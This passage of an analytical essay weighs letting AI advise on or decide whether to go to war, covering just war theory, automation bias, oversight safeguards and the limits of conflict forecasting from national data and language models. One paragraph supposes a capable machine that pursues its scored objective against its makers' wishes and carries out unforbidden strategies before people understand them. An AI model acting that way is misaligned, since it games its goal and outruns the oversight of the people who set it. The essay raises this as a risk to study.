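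He thinks the United States made this mistake in Vietnam. American decision-makers expected the war to follow a formula. They relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, made the number of enemy dead their goal, and dismissed the importance of Vietnamese history and culture. In his view, no technology could have turned the defeat into a victory, and the Americans needed a less grandiose political plan for the region and more concern for the rights and dignity of the Vietnamese people.

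Vietnam only partly supports Renic's argument, because some of the failure was bad forecasting. He quotes the scholar William O'Brien, who wrote that the Americans underestimated the other side's will and staying power, and a better forecaster might have helped with that. The body count is stronger evidence, because it was very close to the victory on points that Wiener had warned about, although in this case people had chosen the points and were pursuing them.

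Libya is a clearer case, because the military forecast was not the problem there. Renic suggests the NATO states should have looked beyond the fighting to what might keep the country from falling apart. Slave markets eventually appeared on the Libyan coast. Renic wants governments to measure success by whether a war leads to a just peace. Writers in the just war tradition disagree about how much such a peace requires. Michael Walzer says the aims of a war must include restoring the peace that existed before it. Brian Orend adds respect for the rights and traditions of the defeated, and decent treatment of the innocent.

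A supporter of the machine could fairly argue that its view of war need not be narrow, because it can forecast the collapse of a state as well as the defeat of an army if someone asks it to. But people still have to decide what to ask. An advisory system could report the odds under several definitions of success and leave the choice to a minister, whereas a system that makes the binding decision has to use one of those definitions.

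Renic wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", a recognition that foresight has limits, that uncertainty never goes away and that unconstrained ambition is dangerous. It is tragic because it accepts that force cannot put right every injustice, and that some injustices cannot be put right at all. A war begun with good intentions and too little prudence can do as much harm as one begun out of malice. A leader with this attitude who was told that victory was 90 per cent certain would presumably want to know what would happen afterwards, and would keep his aims modest in case the forecast was wrong.

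The same humility about forecasts can count in favour of fighting. In February 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and a Ukrainian government that trusted them might have given up. (Renic thinks it is still too early to say how prudent Ukraine's decisions have been.)

He advises governments to protect the time they spend on moral, legal and political argument, even if this makes them slower. He compares this time to the spare capacity that global supply chains lacked when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The supply chains had been very efficient, and they broke down when conditions changed.

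### Wise leaders and real ones

People decided on the wars in Vietnam and Libya without AI, and they made the mistakes that Renic describes. He reasonably predicts that AI would make leaders worse at asking about a just peace, but he gives no evidence that a cabinet is more likely to ask about it without AI.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar objection to critics of autonomous weapons in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that they compare the machine with an idealised person who sees the situation accurately, reasons well, controls negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat. He also doubts the value of compassion in combat, arguing that soldiers do not need it to obey the laws of war, that stress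 and anger do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results.

The research on overconfidence and hawkish biases counts against idealising political leaders as much as it does against idealising soldiers. Compassion can even help to start a war. The governments that intervened in Libya, for example, said they were protecting civilians. If countries seldom have wise and compassionate leaders, Weizenbaum needs to show that the leaders they do have would decide better than a computer.

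The comparison between soldiers and governments is not exact. A soldier under fire may have seconds to act, while a government considering war usually has days or months. Discussion in that time can catch errors that come from haste or exhaustion, even if it may not cure hawkish biases. Heller also judges weapons by how well they follow an existing body of law. The UN Charter sets out when a government may use force, but a lawful war can still be foolish, and there are no agreed rules for judging whether a war is wise that anyone could program.

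Another of Heller's arguments raises difficulties for full delegation. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, and that a human should decide afresh each time. Heller replies that an autonomous weapon follows the targeting rules people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills someone, a person has decided to kill.

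If the same is true of a machine that starts wars, the people who set its objective have already made the decision, perhaps years before the crisis. That answers the worry that no human would have decided. But the proposal then loses much of its appeal, because it was meant to take the decision away from fallible people. A decision made in advance also doesn't meet Heyns's demand for a fresh one, and that demand seems stronger for wars than for targets. Targeting rules deal with recurring situations, such as an approaching missile, while each crisis between states has features that nobody could have considered years earlier.

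Heller accepts one worry about autonomous weapons and the start of wars, which is that democracies may go to war more easily if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. He calls this the most persuasive objection to such weapons, though he points out that it applies to most weapons of the past century. Critics can also apply the objection to unwise leaders. A president with no wisdom and little compassion may still hesitate to send soldiers to their deaths because voters will punish him.

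### If the machine were much more capable

Some of the objections are about current technology. Renic mentions biased training data, language models that generate false information, and errors that are hard to find because nobody can see how the system reached its answer. Better engineering might fix all of these problems. A machine with good information and reasons that people could check would also meet Moor's standard, which would make it hard to dismiss as an outsider.

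Whether Weizenbaum's argument holds depends on why compassion matters. If it matters because it makes leaders notice suffering they would otherwise ignore, then a capable machine could give suffering its proper weight without feeling anything, and the argument would fail. But compassion may matter in itself, because nobody should send people to die without being able to grasp what that means. In that case the argument would hold however good the machine's decisions became.

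This second version can mean accepting more unjustified wars. Suppose that over a century a country's leaders would start three such wars and the machine would start one. Anyone who still insisted on a human choice would be accepting two extra wars, which is a lot to ask of the people who would die in them. Weizenbaum seems committed to something like this, since he objected to computers in such roles even when they were right.

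A more capable machine that understood people well would know that its makers wanted their country to survive, so it would be less likely to misread them as crudely as the monkey's paw did. But a machine trained to collect points rather than to do what its makers want could understand them perfectly and still go on collecting points. It would also be better at finding strategies that nobody had thought to forbid, and might carry them out before anyone understood them. Wiener compared this to slavery, in which an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. His warning becomes more serious as machines improve, unless engineers also learn to give them exactly the purpose they intend.

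The engineers would still need to know what purpose to intend, and this part of Renic's argument holds however capable the machine is. Moor supports Renic here, although he is willing to let computers decide a great deal. The only decisions he would always forbid them are those about people's basic goals and values, and the priorities among these. People use their basic values to judge every other decision, so if a computer changed those values, they would have no standard left to judge the change by.

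Moor thought we would lose very little by this ban, because people rarely change their basic goals. That is plausible for medicine or traffic, but in a decision on war the priorities themselves are often in dispute. Two Ukrainians may agree on every forecast, and both may value human life and their country's territory, yet one would fight on for Crimea and the other would give it up to end the killing. Unless the country had already decided how to weigh lives against territory, in enough detail to cover the crisis it faced, the machine's decision would settle that question.

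## The case for a machine that advises and a leader who decides

A country can let its people set its priorities by using the machine only as an adviser. The machine would estimate how likely an attack is, what losses a war would bring and how the enemy would respond, and the leader would decide whether that justified fighting. The two Ukrainians who disagree about Crimea could read the same forecast and still argue about what to do.

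This arrangement is appealing because leaders would get help with their errors without having to obey a computer. But the advice would prevent few bad wars if leaders ignored it whenever they disliked it, which was the argument for making the machine's verdict binding. Leaders who accepted the advice without thinking would, in effect, be letting the machine decide.

### What the machine could add

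Deeks and colleagues expected algorithms to play a part in almost every step before the final decision, which leaders would still make. Software might estimate whether an attack is imminent, which some states and scholars accept as grounds for striking first. It might also improve war games, which currently rely on people playing the enemy. A program that modelled the enemy's capabilities and past behaviour might predict more accurately how events would unfold.

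In a 2025 article, the philosopher Karina Vold looks more closely at the senior commanders who advise political leaders on war. She set out to find possible benefits of AI because other researchers had already explored the risks, and she does not claim that the benefits outweigh them. She cites Sjøgren, who interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition here means the quick recognition that experts acquire through long practice, as when a radiologist diagnoses a disease from an X-ray at a glance. Kahneman distrusted it because biases shape it, and wanted structured procedures or algorithms to check it. Vold thinks commanders cannot do without intuition in a crisis, and would use AI to sharpen it.

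One of her suggestions is to have software narrow the options. A 2023 US Army handbook allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop a single plan, which he often chooses by intuition. A trained system could compare and rank many plans, taking account of the terrain, the weather, the forces on both sides and the civilians in the area. Software could also improve commanders' mental models, their simplified pictures of a situation, perhaps by drawing diagrams of how the main parts relate.

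Vold also suggests that a smartwatch could warn exhausted advisers about a high heart rate or too many hours awake. The advisers in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001, for example, were visibly short of sleep. Vold accepts that this monitoring might feel like surveillance unless it was voluntary.

Help with fatigue seems the safest of these ideas because it doesn't affect which option looks best. Ranking plans is riskier because Vold's system would rank them by how well they achieve a mission's objective, and a government still considering war has not yet decided that there should be a mission. If every plan on the list is military, the best of them may still be worse than a negotiation that nobody entered into the system. Vold's evidence is mostly about how people think. She describes systems that someone could build, but nobody yet knows whether they would help in a real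 crisis.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes hope that AI could help leaders understand an enemy's fears. They summarise their argument in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the policy report of an Australian National University project that ran from 2022 to 2025. They want leaders in a nuclear crisis to have what they call security dilemma sensibility. Leaders with this sensibility are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have helped cause that fear. AI might support this by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook.

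Wheeler and Holmes apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. These thought experiments can show how a computer might have helped, but not that it would have. The American advance towards the Yalu suggests one limit, since a system that detected Chinese fears would have repeated a warning that Washington had already dismissed. The system might still have made a difference if officials had trusted their own computer more than a hostile government, which is conceivable.

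Wheeler and Holmes want AI to complement leaders, not replace them. According to *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of their paper, they argue that AI can interpret data and suggest actions but cannot experience fear or trust. They worry that leaders who rely on it too heavily would neglect the face-to-face meetings where trust often develops.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that using AI in early warning and intelligence could also greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide. But a government could instead use AI's faster analysis to act sooner.

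### Trusting the machine too much

Letting a leader overrule an automated system improves decisions only if he can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose a system correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions about an enemy's intentions, and a leader working alone gets 70 right. If he always follows the system, he will get 80 right. If he overrules it in ten cases where it is wrong and none where it is right, he will get 90. But if he also overrules it in 15 cases where it is right, he will get 75, fewer than if he had always followed it.

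Automation bias would keep this leader at 80, because he would never notice the system's mistakes. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a computer, and it could take him back down to 70.

Deeks and colleagues suggest that automation bias may arise because people assume a computer's answer rests on indisputable science or on calculations beyond human ability, or because they are afraid of wrongly overruling it. Deeks and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in decisions on war, where wrongly rejecting a recommendation to use force could have enormous consequences. Wrongly dismissing a warning is also more visible than wrongly acting on one. A leader who dismisses a warning and is then attacked will be blamed for the rest of his life, while one who strikes first may never find out that no attack was coming.

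Some of the experimental evidence is encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers, had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and concludes that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk.

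The comparison does not prove that training caused the difference, since people who join a military academy probably differ from the public in other ways. It also concerns soldiers, while politicians usually make the final decision on war. Many heads of government have had neither kind of training, so they may behave more like the public than like the soldiers.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about trusting AI as a crisis escalates. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe hypothetical systems, vary several features at once and see which ones change people's answers. In his summary for Erskine's report, Lushenko writes that the officers generally trusted AI, but that their trust depended on conditions including non-lethal use, high precision, human oversight, protection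 for both civilians and soldiers, a contribution to the mission's success, and regulation, especially international regulation.

The officers in Lushenko's study judged descriptions of systems, so the results show what makes a system seem trustworthy but not whether officers can tell when it is wrong. The importance of human oversight in the results is somewhat reassuring, but an officer may trust a forecast because someone else supervises the system, while the supervisor assumes that officers will examine the forecast. The forecast could then reach the president without anyone having checked it properly.

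Leaders may also trust forecasts selectively. A president who already wants a war can show his cabinet a forecast that supports it and withhold one that does not. He could do the same with an intelligence chief's reports, but the chief might object or resign, which software will not do. Used this way, an advisory system could make some wars easier to start and prevent very few, even if its forecasts were fairly accurate on average.

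### When approval becomes a formality

Even a leader who wants to think for himself may have little left to decide if he has no time to check the machine's advice. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) describes a workshop on AI and nuclear command where presenters worried more about outputs that were meant to support a rapid decision and that nobody could validate than about outputs people could check without time pressure. If a warning arrives ten minutes before a leader must act, and checking it would take a day, his approval adds very little.

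Mistakes may also grow before they reach the leader. Deeks and colleagues describe a cascade, in which a small bias in one algorithm's recommendation feeds into a second algorithm and then a third. Suppose the real chance of an attack is 20 per cent, and three systems in a row each overstate the figure they receive by 30 per cent. The leader will see a figure of 44 per cent. He may make the final decision himself, but he will base it on an estimate more than twice the real risk.

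Several agencies may have their own systems, which could help expose such mistakes. But if the foreign ministry's system puts the chance of an attack at 15 per cent and the defence ministry's puts it at 60 per cent, somebody needs to find out why they differ. Otherwise the leader will probably choose the figure he prefers, or the one from the minister he trusts more.

Agreement between systems can be misleading too. In another of the project's briefs, Sarah Logan of the Australian National University writes that commercial companies dominate the collection of data for language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, and that intelligence agencies cannot easily check the data they buy. Much of it comes from the internet and is in English. If two agencies use models trained on similar text, both may make the same mistake and each may treat the other's answer as confirmation.

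It would help if the systems could show how they reached their estimates. A neural network, a common form of machine learning, learns how much weight to give each piece of information, and its designers often cannot see those weightings, so they may not know whether a warning came mainly from troop movements or from social media. Deeks and colleagues warn that leaders told an attack is 90 per cent likely might act without understanding where the figure came from. They think a system should in principle be able to show the information behind its estimate, such as satellite images of troops, stockpiles of weapons and the other state's past behaviour. Leaders could then add what they knew and notice what was missing.

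Deeks and colleagues expect human decisions to become less meaningful as algorithms become more advanced. That seems too strong as a general rule. A more advanced system that set out its evidence and several interpretations of it would give a leader a better basis for deciding than a percentage alone. But the leader would need time to read it all, and in an emergency might look only at the percentage.

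### What a state might stop learning

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis worry about how these systems would change a government over many years. They argue that states can learn much as people do, by reviewing what they did and changing their rules and habits. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war. Gordon Brown announced the inquiry in 2009, and it reported in 2016. It found that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then re-examined how advice and information reached ministers.

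AI could make such reviews harder. New systems would redirect information and disrupt chains of command, at least for a while. A later inquiry might be able to see what a system had concluded but not why. Automation bias could also become official procedure, for example if a department cut the time for checking forecasts because the checks seemed unnecessary. And because machine learning relies on past data, it may favour what states have done before and make new options harder to see.

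Erskine and Davis think a state affected in these ways would respond less to criticism from abroad. Other countries can condemn an unlawful war, but their condemnation will not change much if the government that started the war cannot work out what went wrong or reform itself. Erskine and Davis fear that if many states had the same problem, the international rules restraining war could weaken.

This warning is plausible, but Erskine and Davis offer it as a starting point for research and have no example of a state that AI has already weakened in this way. States were not very good learners to begin with, since they kept starting wars even as their record of winning them got worse. Deeks and colleagues also see a possible benefit. States' legal duty to take reasonable care would require them to test an algorithm before using it and to understand its limits. A government that did this might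 be able to explain its decision more clearly than an official who relied on experience or intuition.

An inquiry might even rerun the software with different information to see whether its advice changed, a test it could not run on a former prime minister's decision. To allow this, the government would have to keep the old version of the system and the data it used, and let investigators examine both.

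### Proposed safeguards

Many of the briefs in Erskine's report recommend training. Erskine wants political and military leaders to understand that these systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". She also wants designers to include reminders of a system's limits and avoid making it seem human. The Military Academy results give some support to training, although students in the research that Kahneman and Renshon reviewed still showed a bias after learning about it.

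Davis wants experienced officers and intelligence specialists, not just technicians, to be central to any decision that involves AI. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes a "challenge function" within government that would question AI-based intelligence analysis. He would set it up well before any crisis, so that questioning the computer became routine. This might work better than ordinary group discussion, which did not reduce hawkish biases in the experiments by Kertzer and his co-authors. But the challengers would need their own sources of information, since they could hardly detect an error in the software if everything they knew came from it.

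Benjamin Zala of Monash University would limit what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. He gives priority to uses such as working out how to evade an incoming attack and checking that states comply with arms control agreements. Such a limit is attractive because it does not require anyone to stay alert during a crisis. A government could apply the same idea to advisory systems by letting them estimate the chance of an attack but forbidding them to recommend war. Leaders would then have to make the value judgements themselves, although a bad estimate could still mislead them.

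Renic proposes testing the people as well as the software. Virtual reality exercises could speed up a simulated crisis until the participants stopped thinking about the ethics of what they were doing or became unable to override the system. Organisers could also plant false forecasts and count how many the participants caught, to get some idea of whether the training and the challengers were working.

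Most of these safeguards take time. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient checks on AI slow a state's decisions so much that they weaken its ability to deter an attack. Such delay matters when a state is responding to missiles, but much less when it is deciding whether to invade another country. A government planning an invasion over several weeks has time to spend a few days questioning a forecast.

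### What governments are known to be doing

Governments already use AI in intelligence analysis. Logan cites a report in which Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security noted that many of the country's agencies were setting up boards to govern their use of AI and were aware of the risk of biased data.

Raven Sentry came closer to predicting an enemy's decisions. US special forces intelligence officers and Silicon Valley contractors developed it between 2019 and 2021 to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan from data on past violence and weather, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. It was reportedly 70 per cent accurate, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often it raised false alarms. The war had begun years earlier, so Raven Sentry played no part in the decision to start it. Rhombus Power, a consultancy, says its software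 predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about four months in advance, but this is the company's account of its own product.

There is more evidence of AI in targeting and military planning. Erskine and Miller mention the systems Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* cites reports from war zones that armed forces are increasingly building AI into their decisions. Scale AI, an American company, has promoted a version of Meta's language model for planning military and intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. According to *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, commanders are especially interested in using AI at the operational level of war, where they have to combine a lot of information quickly. These uses mainly concern how to fight, but faster planning may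 also make it easier for a government to start a war.

There is much less evidence about advice on whether to use force. The Chinese foreign ministry's system only assessed risks. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says states have begun to use advanced AI in their military postures, diplomacy and decision-making, but that covers much more than decisions on war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls AI's role in the national security of nuclear-armed states "still-nascent".

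In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged the US Department of War to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. He also warned against reducing human involvement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. His recommendation is not evidence that the department already uses language models to advise leaders on going to war.

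Governments may be using algorithms in decisions about force more than they have disclosed. They rarely explain in detail how they make these decisions, and Deeks and colleagues think they may be reluctant even to admit that algorithms were involved. Officials themselves may not always know. A president could read in an intelligence briefing that an attack is likely without realising that the estimate began with a computer program.

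## Can national data show how a war would end?

A machine needs good forecasts whether it advises on war or makes the decision, and the original proposal assumes that national data can provide them. Political scientists have worked with such data since the 1960s, so there is some evidence about how much anyone can predict from it.

### Turning a country into a number

The usual measure of a state's strength is the Composite Index of National Capability. Its data come from the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers every state from 1816 to 2022. The index uses six measures: military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, says it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the index.

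To calculate the index, researchers add up each of the six measures for all states in a given year. They divide each state's figure by the world total to get its share, then average its six shares. Scores range from 0, for a state with none of the world's capabilities, to 1, for a state with all of them. Here is the calculation for two invented states.

| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
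|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 12% | 2% |
| Military personnel | 4% | 6% |
| Energy use | 8% | 1% |
| Iron and steel | 6% | 1% |
| Urban population | 3% | 1% |
| Total population | 3% | 1% |
| Average | 6% | 2% |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.02 |

State A is three times as strong as State B by this measure, even though B has the larger army. To estimate A's chance of winning from this ratio, a researcher has to find out how often sides with a similar advantage won past wars.

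The index counts all six measures equally. State A would have the same score if it had 12 per cent of the world's city dwellers and 3 per cent of the world's military spending, although it would probably be a less dangerous enemy.

In an earlier version of the data, a single typing error among 72,000 entries roughly doubled Russia's apparent strength against every rival. The entry gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million, and this raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11.

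Missing data can also distort a state's score. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) reports that about 17 per cent of the yearly entries for states lack at least one measure, in which case the project averages the others. In its worked example, a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031. If the last figure were missing, the state would score 0.022, even though it would be no weaker.

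The count of soldiers leaves out reserves and describes the army on 1 January, so a country that called up men in March and sent them home by December would look no stronger in the data. A government considering war would have more recent figures, at least for its own forces. It would be less sure of its rival's troop numbers, because states sometimes misstate them.

The Correlates of War Project designed the index to measure what scholars agreed were the main parts of a state's general capabilities, not to be the best predictor of success in war. Its documentation mentions "mounting evidence" that the two differ in important ways.

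### Does the stronger side win?

Russia's score in 1904 was 0.11, more than double Japan's, but Russia lost the war that began between them that year. In *The Deficiency of Disparity*, Steinback and Childs (2023) attribute Japan's victory to the better quality of its forces and its greater ability to use them away from home. An army far from the fighting adds as much to a country's score as one at the front.

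Steinback and Childs also object that the index assumes a country will put everything it has into a war, although most wars are limited and some end before an economy can mobilise. They say it counts the Soviet Union's wasteful use of energy as strength and leaves out nuclear weapons. It also omits foreign help, which can decide a war. In 1987, for example, France used limited force and carefully chosen aid to help Chad drive out Libyan troops.

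These are good reasons to distrust a forecast for a particular war. But Steinback and Childs deliberately chose wars in which the weaker side won or held out, so their cases cannot show how often weaker sides do so. If the side with the higher score won four wars in five, the index would still be useful to a government that had no other information.

Some researchers have tried to improve the measure by subtracting what a country needs to keep its people alive. *The Balance of Power and War* describes one such measure, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year and bare subsistence costs $1,000 a person. A country of 50 million people would have $950 billion left for other purposes, including war, while a country of 500 million would have $500 billion. On the older index, the second country's larger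 population would raise its score.

There is some evidence that subtracting costs from measures of national power improves their predictions. A study whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *World Order* found that net measures predicted the results of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross ones. Outperforming gross measures is a modest standard, though, and the abstract gives no figure for how often the net measures were right.

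*The Balance of Power and War* also describes a 2019 approach by Carroll and Kenkel, who gave the six components to a machine-learning program separately instead of averaging them first. The program, an ensemble of several prediction methods, could learn from past conflicts between pairs of states how much soldiers or steel had mattered. It estimated the probability that one country would defeat the other if they fought, which is much closer to what a government would want than a ratio.

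A program like this has to do better than a guess that uses no national data. In Lindley and Schildkraut's list of large wars, the side that started the war won 55 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gave every initiator a 55 per cent chance of winning would have an average squared error of about 0.25. A program that scored 0.22 would remove only about a tenth of that error.

It would also have to do this for wars it had not learned from. Each war has twelve figures, six for each side, and there are only a few dozen large wars to learn from, so a flexible program could reproduce the past almost perfectly by memorising coincidences. *The Balance of Power and War* gives another reason not to expect too much from new measures of power: they all correlate strongly with each other.

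### Will there be a war at all?

*The Balance of Power and War* also tests whether the ratio of two states' scores helps predict confrontations between them, using data from 1816 to 2014. In the first version of the test, which took into account which country started a confrontation, a state was more likely to start one the stronger it was compared with the other. Very unequal pairs were less likely to fight in the second version, which left out who had started it.

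The first result suggests that an imbalance of power is dangerous, and the second that it keeps the peace. The author admits not knowing why the results differ. In both versions the ratio made a negligible difference to the chance of a confrontation, so a machine that relied on it would have very little basis for a decision.

The VIEWS project uses more ambitious methods. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) invited research teams to predict deaths in armed conflicts involving at least one state, including civil wars. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper by one of the teams, each team had to forecast the battle deaths in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers kept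 them sealed until the results came in.

In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. This one also required them to show their uncertainty, for example by giving a country a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a small chance of thousands. The test is fair because nobody can adjust a forecast after the event. A government would also learn more from the small chance of thousands of deaths than from an average. But the number of deaths does not show who is winning, or whether either side will get what it is fighting for.

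A team in such a contest could also be highly accurate and still miss every new war. Most peaceful countries stay peaceful from one month to the next, and most wars continue, so a team that always predicted no change would be right about almost every country.

Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, used several kinds of machine learning to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia a year ahead. They had two decades of detailed records and hundreds of yearly risk factors. The models reliably identified places where violence was high and persistent, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. The researchers concluded that even with such rich data, the models fell short of a workable early-warning system. Violence within a country is different from war between states, but attacks by one state on another are much rarer, which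 should make them harder to learn from.

Because attacks are rare, even a very good detector could give mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack comes in one month in 1,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet months. Over 100,000 months, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet months. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be correct. A leader who struck first at every alarm would start about ten needless wars for each attack prevented.

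The data used to train a detector can hide how rare disputes are. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) used Cold War data in which each case was one pair of states in one year. A militarised dispute began in 892 of the 27,737 cases, or about 3 per cent. The training set contained 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases, which gave the program plenty of disputes to learn from but made disputes seem as common as peace.

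Suppose a program trained in this way caught 90 per cent of disputes and gave false alarms in 10 per cent of peaceful cases. In the training set, 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. In the remaining cases, which included only 392 disputes and more than 26,000 peaceful years, about 12 per cent would be right. The program would distinguish disputes from peaceful years equally well in both sets, but an official who had seen only the training result would trust its alarms far too much.

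An alarm is more likely to be right once a crisis has begun. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* reports that 17 per cent of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. If the chance of war is 17 per cent, an alarm from a detector with the same 99 per cent and 1 per cent rates would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

Those rates would probably not hold in a crisis, however. Armies move and governments make threats even when nobody intends to attack, so cases that will end peacefully start to look like those that will lead to war. If 20 per cent of the crises that end without war set off false alarms, only about half of all alarms would be correct.

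### AI forecasters in 2026

Newer systems use language models, which can read news reports and official documents, so they do not have to rely on tables of national data. These systems have improved very quickly. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast world events, launched a continuing comparison between AI systems and people. People were still ahead then, but Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

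Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, with people third and fourth.

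Speed is one of the main advantages of AI forecasting systems. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system worked through election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Some systems combine several language models, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer.

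Developers can also give a system only the information available on some past date, see what it would have predicted, and change its instructions. A government might use this method to test a machine on old crises. It would have to be careful with famous ones, because the ordinary text used to train a language model includes accounts of how they ended.

The same forecaster warns that tournament wins are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", and says the systems are sometimes too confident, handle probability badly or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Even so, sceptics can no longer argue that language models are bad at forecasting political events in general. It is less clear whether they are good at forecasting wars, because the tournaments cover many subjects. One of the cup's questions, for example, was about restrictions on data centres.

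*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested leading language models on an ongoing war, so they could not have read the result. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability a model gave and what had happened by the cutoff date, so always answering 50 per cent would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.72, an average gap of 28 percentage points, and scored 0.74 on the outbreak of the war and its military spread.

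The models therefore seem to have done better than chance, but this way of scoring rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A model that estimates 70 per cent will score 0.58 on average, while one that estimates 100 per cent will score 0.70. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* acknowledges that some models' bold estimates may have inflated their scores. Squaring the gaps between estimates and outcomes would remove this advantage, because an estimate of 70 per cent would then get the best average score.

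Most tournament questions do not ask what would happen if a government attacked or held back. Questions of this "if" form are called conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

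Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead, because leaders choose when to fight. Imagine an army that is ready for war half the time. It wins 80 per cent of the wars it starts when it is ready and 20 per cent of those it starts when it is not. Its generals know when it is ready, so they launch nine out of ten of their attacks then. The army therefore wins 74 per cent of the wars it starts, but it would win only 50 per cent if it attacked at random times.

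A machine trained on this record, but without data on readiness, would correctly predict a 74 per cent chance of victory if the generals chose to attack. If the machine itself ordered an attack at a random moment, the chance would be only 50 per cent, because the generals would no longer be using their private knowledge of readiness to choose the moment. This problem would be smaller with an advisory system, because the generals could still refuse to attack when they were not ready.

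### What the figures leave out

The Correlates of War Project lists many factors that its index omits, including location, terrain, political institutions, and the competence of the people who run a country's security. It had reasons for leaving some of them out. An island's position, for example, may protect it from one enemy but not another, so no single figure for the island would be right.

Renic adds morale, will, luck and chance. He thinks a public ranking such as Global Firepower, which compares 145 militaries by their size, equipment, finances, geography and resources, covers important causes of victory. But he worries that leaders would judge a war less well if a machine encouraged them to look only at causes they could measure.

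The forecasts of a quick Russian victory in 2022 show how large the resulting mistake can be. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, concludes that experts grossly overestimated Russia's military capabilities, dismissed Ukraine's chances of effective resistance, and were remarkably certain of their judgments. The report notes that the attack itself was foreseen, so experts did better at predicting whether there would be a war than how it would go.

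A machine working from national data would very likely have favoured Russia too, because Russia was far stronger on the usual measures. Steinback and Childs attribute Russia's poor performance to low readiness, low morale and outdated methods of fighting, and say Western equipment, training and intelligence gave Ukraine important advantages.

Some of these things were easier to know in advance than others. An inspector could in principle have found out whether Russian units were ready, and soldiers' messages or desertions might have given some evidence of morale. A language model can read such reports, so Renic's point about unmeasured causes is a stronger objection to a machine that uses only tables of figures than to the newer systems. But the reports may be rare or misleading until fighting starts and tests morale.

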